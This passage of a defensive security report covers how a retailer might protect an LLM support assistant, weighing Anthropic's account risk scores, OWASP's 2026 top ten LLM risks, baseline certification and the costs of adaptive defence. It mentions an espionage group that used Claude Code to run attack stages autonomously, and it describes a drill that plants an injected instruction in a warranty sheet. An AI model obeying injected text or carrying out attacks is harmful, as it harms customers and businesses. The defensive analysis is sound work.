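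The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (*r* = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group's software set it apart by letting Claude Code carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next, a capability for which ATT&CK had no identifier.

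The techniques an attacker used were more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Anthropic's own risk score measures how concerning an account's use of the model was, so it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify. The data are still good evidence against ranking attackers by the number of ATT&CK techniques they use. A retailer that ranks its defences by the number of techniques they cover has a similar problem, since rules for twenty minor techniques may protect it less than one cap on refunds.

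The study's labels are also out of date. It appeared in June 2026 but uses version 18 of ATT&CK, and it reports defence evasion by 84.4% of the accounts. Dividing that figure between the newer Stealth and Defense Impairment categories would require classifying the activity again.

### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP published its third list of the top ten risks for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media reported the order, and Infosecurity Magazine and ReversingLabs reported the previous ranks.

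| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Where it arises in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Warranty sheets and customers' messages |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Order histories and logs |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The refund tool's permissions |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Weights and software packages |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | The publisher's training data, and any fine-tuning |
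| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Repeated searches and model runs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Invented returns deadlines |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | The standing instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document index |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Links and images in the chat window |

Earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs reports that for this list, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents and found 6,639 detailed enough to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents one-quarter. OWASP gave the vote more weight because it regards the list as a consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn it.

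With those weights, the vote can easily outweigh the incident records. If both parts used a ten-point scale, a risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the incidents would score 7.5, ahead of a risk with 7 from each. Prompt injection is the clearest case, since it would miss the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation appears often in the incident records, but the voters ranked it lower.

OWASP's explanation that companies defend hard against injection is plausible, but it can't be tested with the incident counts, because a high count would have supported ranking injection first and OWASP reads a low one as a sign of effective defence. Counts of blocked attempts would be better evidence, and the retailer can collect those from its own logs.

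Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the vote and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. That agreement is a better reason than any single rank for the retailer to start with the refund tool's permissions. A team that treats the list as a checklist would start at number one and might spend the year's budget on filters for incoming text.

### What a minimum standard achieves

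Many companies lack basic protections, and an annual audit would reveal the gaps. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government, requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, restricted user access and protection against malware. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls probably explain some of so large a difference, but not all of it, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

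Several of the attacks described earlier relied on a stolen key or an unpatched gateway, not on anything specific to a language model. A retailer without multi-factor authentication should add it before hiring anyone to attack its model.

Checklists also let outsiders compare companies. A retailer choosing among five suppliers of support assistants can ask all five for the same certificate, then question the two or three that have one. It can't study five threat models, each with its own diagram and assumptions.

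Compliance checklists also help with accountability. If somebody signed a statement that the company replaces leaked keys within a day, directors and regulators know whom to ask when a leaked key stays valid for five months. An adaptive team makes many small decisions that are harder to trace, unless it records its reasons as carefully as an auditor would.

### What adaptive defence costs

The tests take few resources to run, but investigating alerts takes staff time. At the lower refund threshold, the alert produces 0.37 false alarms a day. If each takes 45 minutes to investigate, that is about 17 minutes of work a day. Twenty rules with the same false alarm rate would take more than five and a half hours a day, most of one analyst's working day. A retailer with two developers can't sustain that, but it can manage the five triggers, a few precise alerts and a dozen stored attacks.

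Changing controls frequently also creates risks. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule to publish fixes faster, and an attacker used the looser rule to publish malware that same week. A team that revises its controls quickly needs to review those revisions as strictly as it reviews changes to the product.

Adaptive defence can also become an empty routine. The team runs the same stored attacks every night, and the tests always pass because it has already fixed those problems. It holds a quarterly meeting about the threat model but changes nothing. Managers start counting tests, so developers write easy ones.

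An unannounced exercise can expose this. The head of security plants a harmless instruction in one live warranty sheet, telling the assistant to mention an unusual word, and times how long staff take to find it. If a customer reports it first, the team has been relying too heavily on the nightly tests. The team should also review its alerts. If a rule has fired forty times and staff have closed every alert within a minute, the team should repair or delete the rule before someone closes an alert about a real attack just as quickly.
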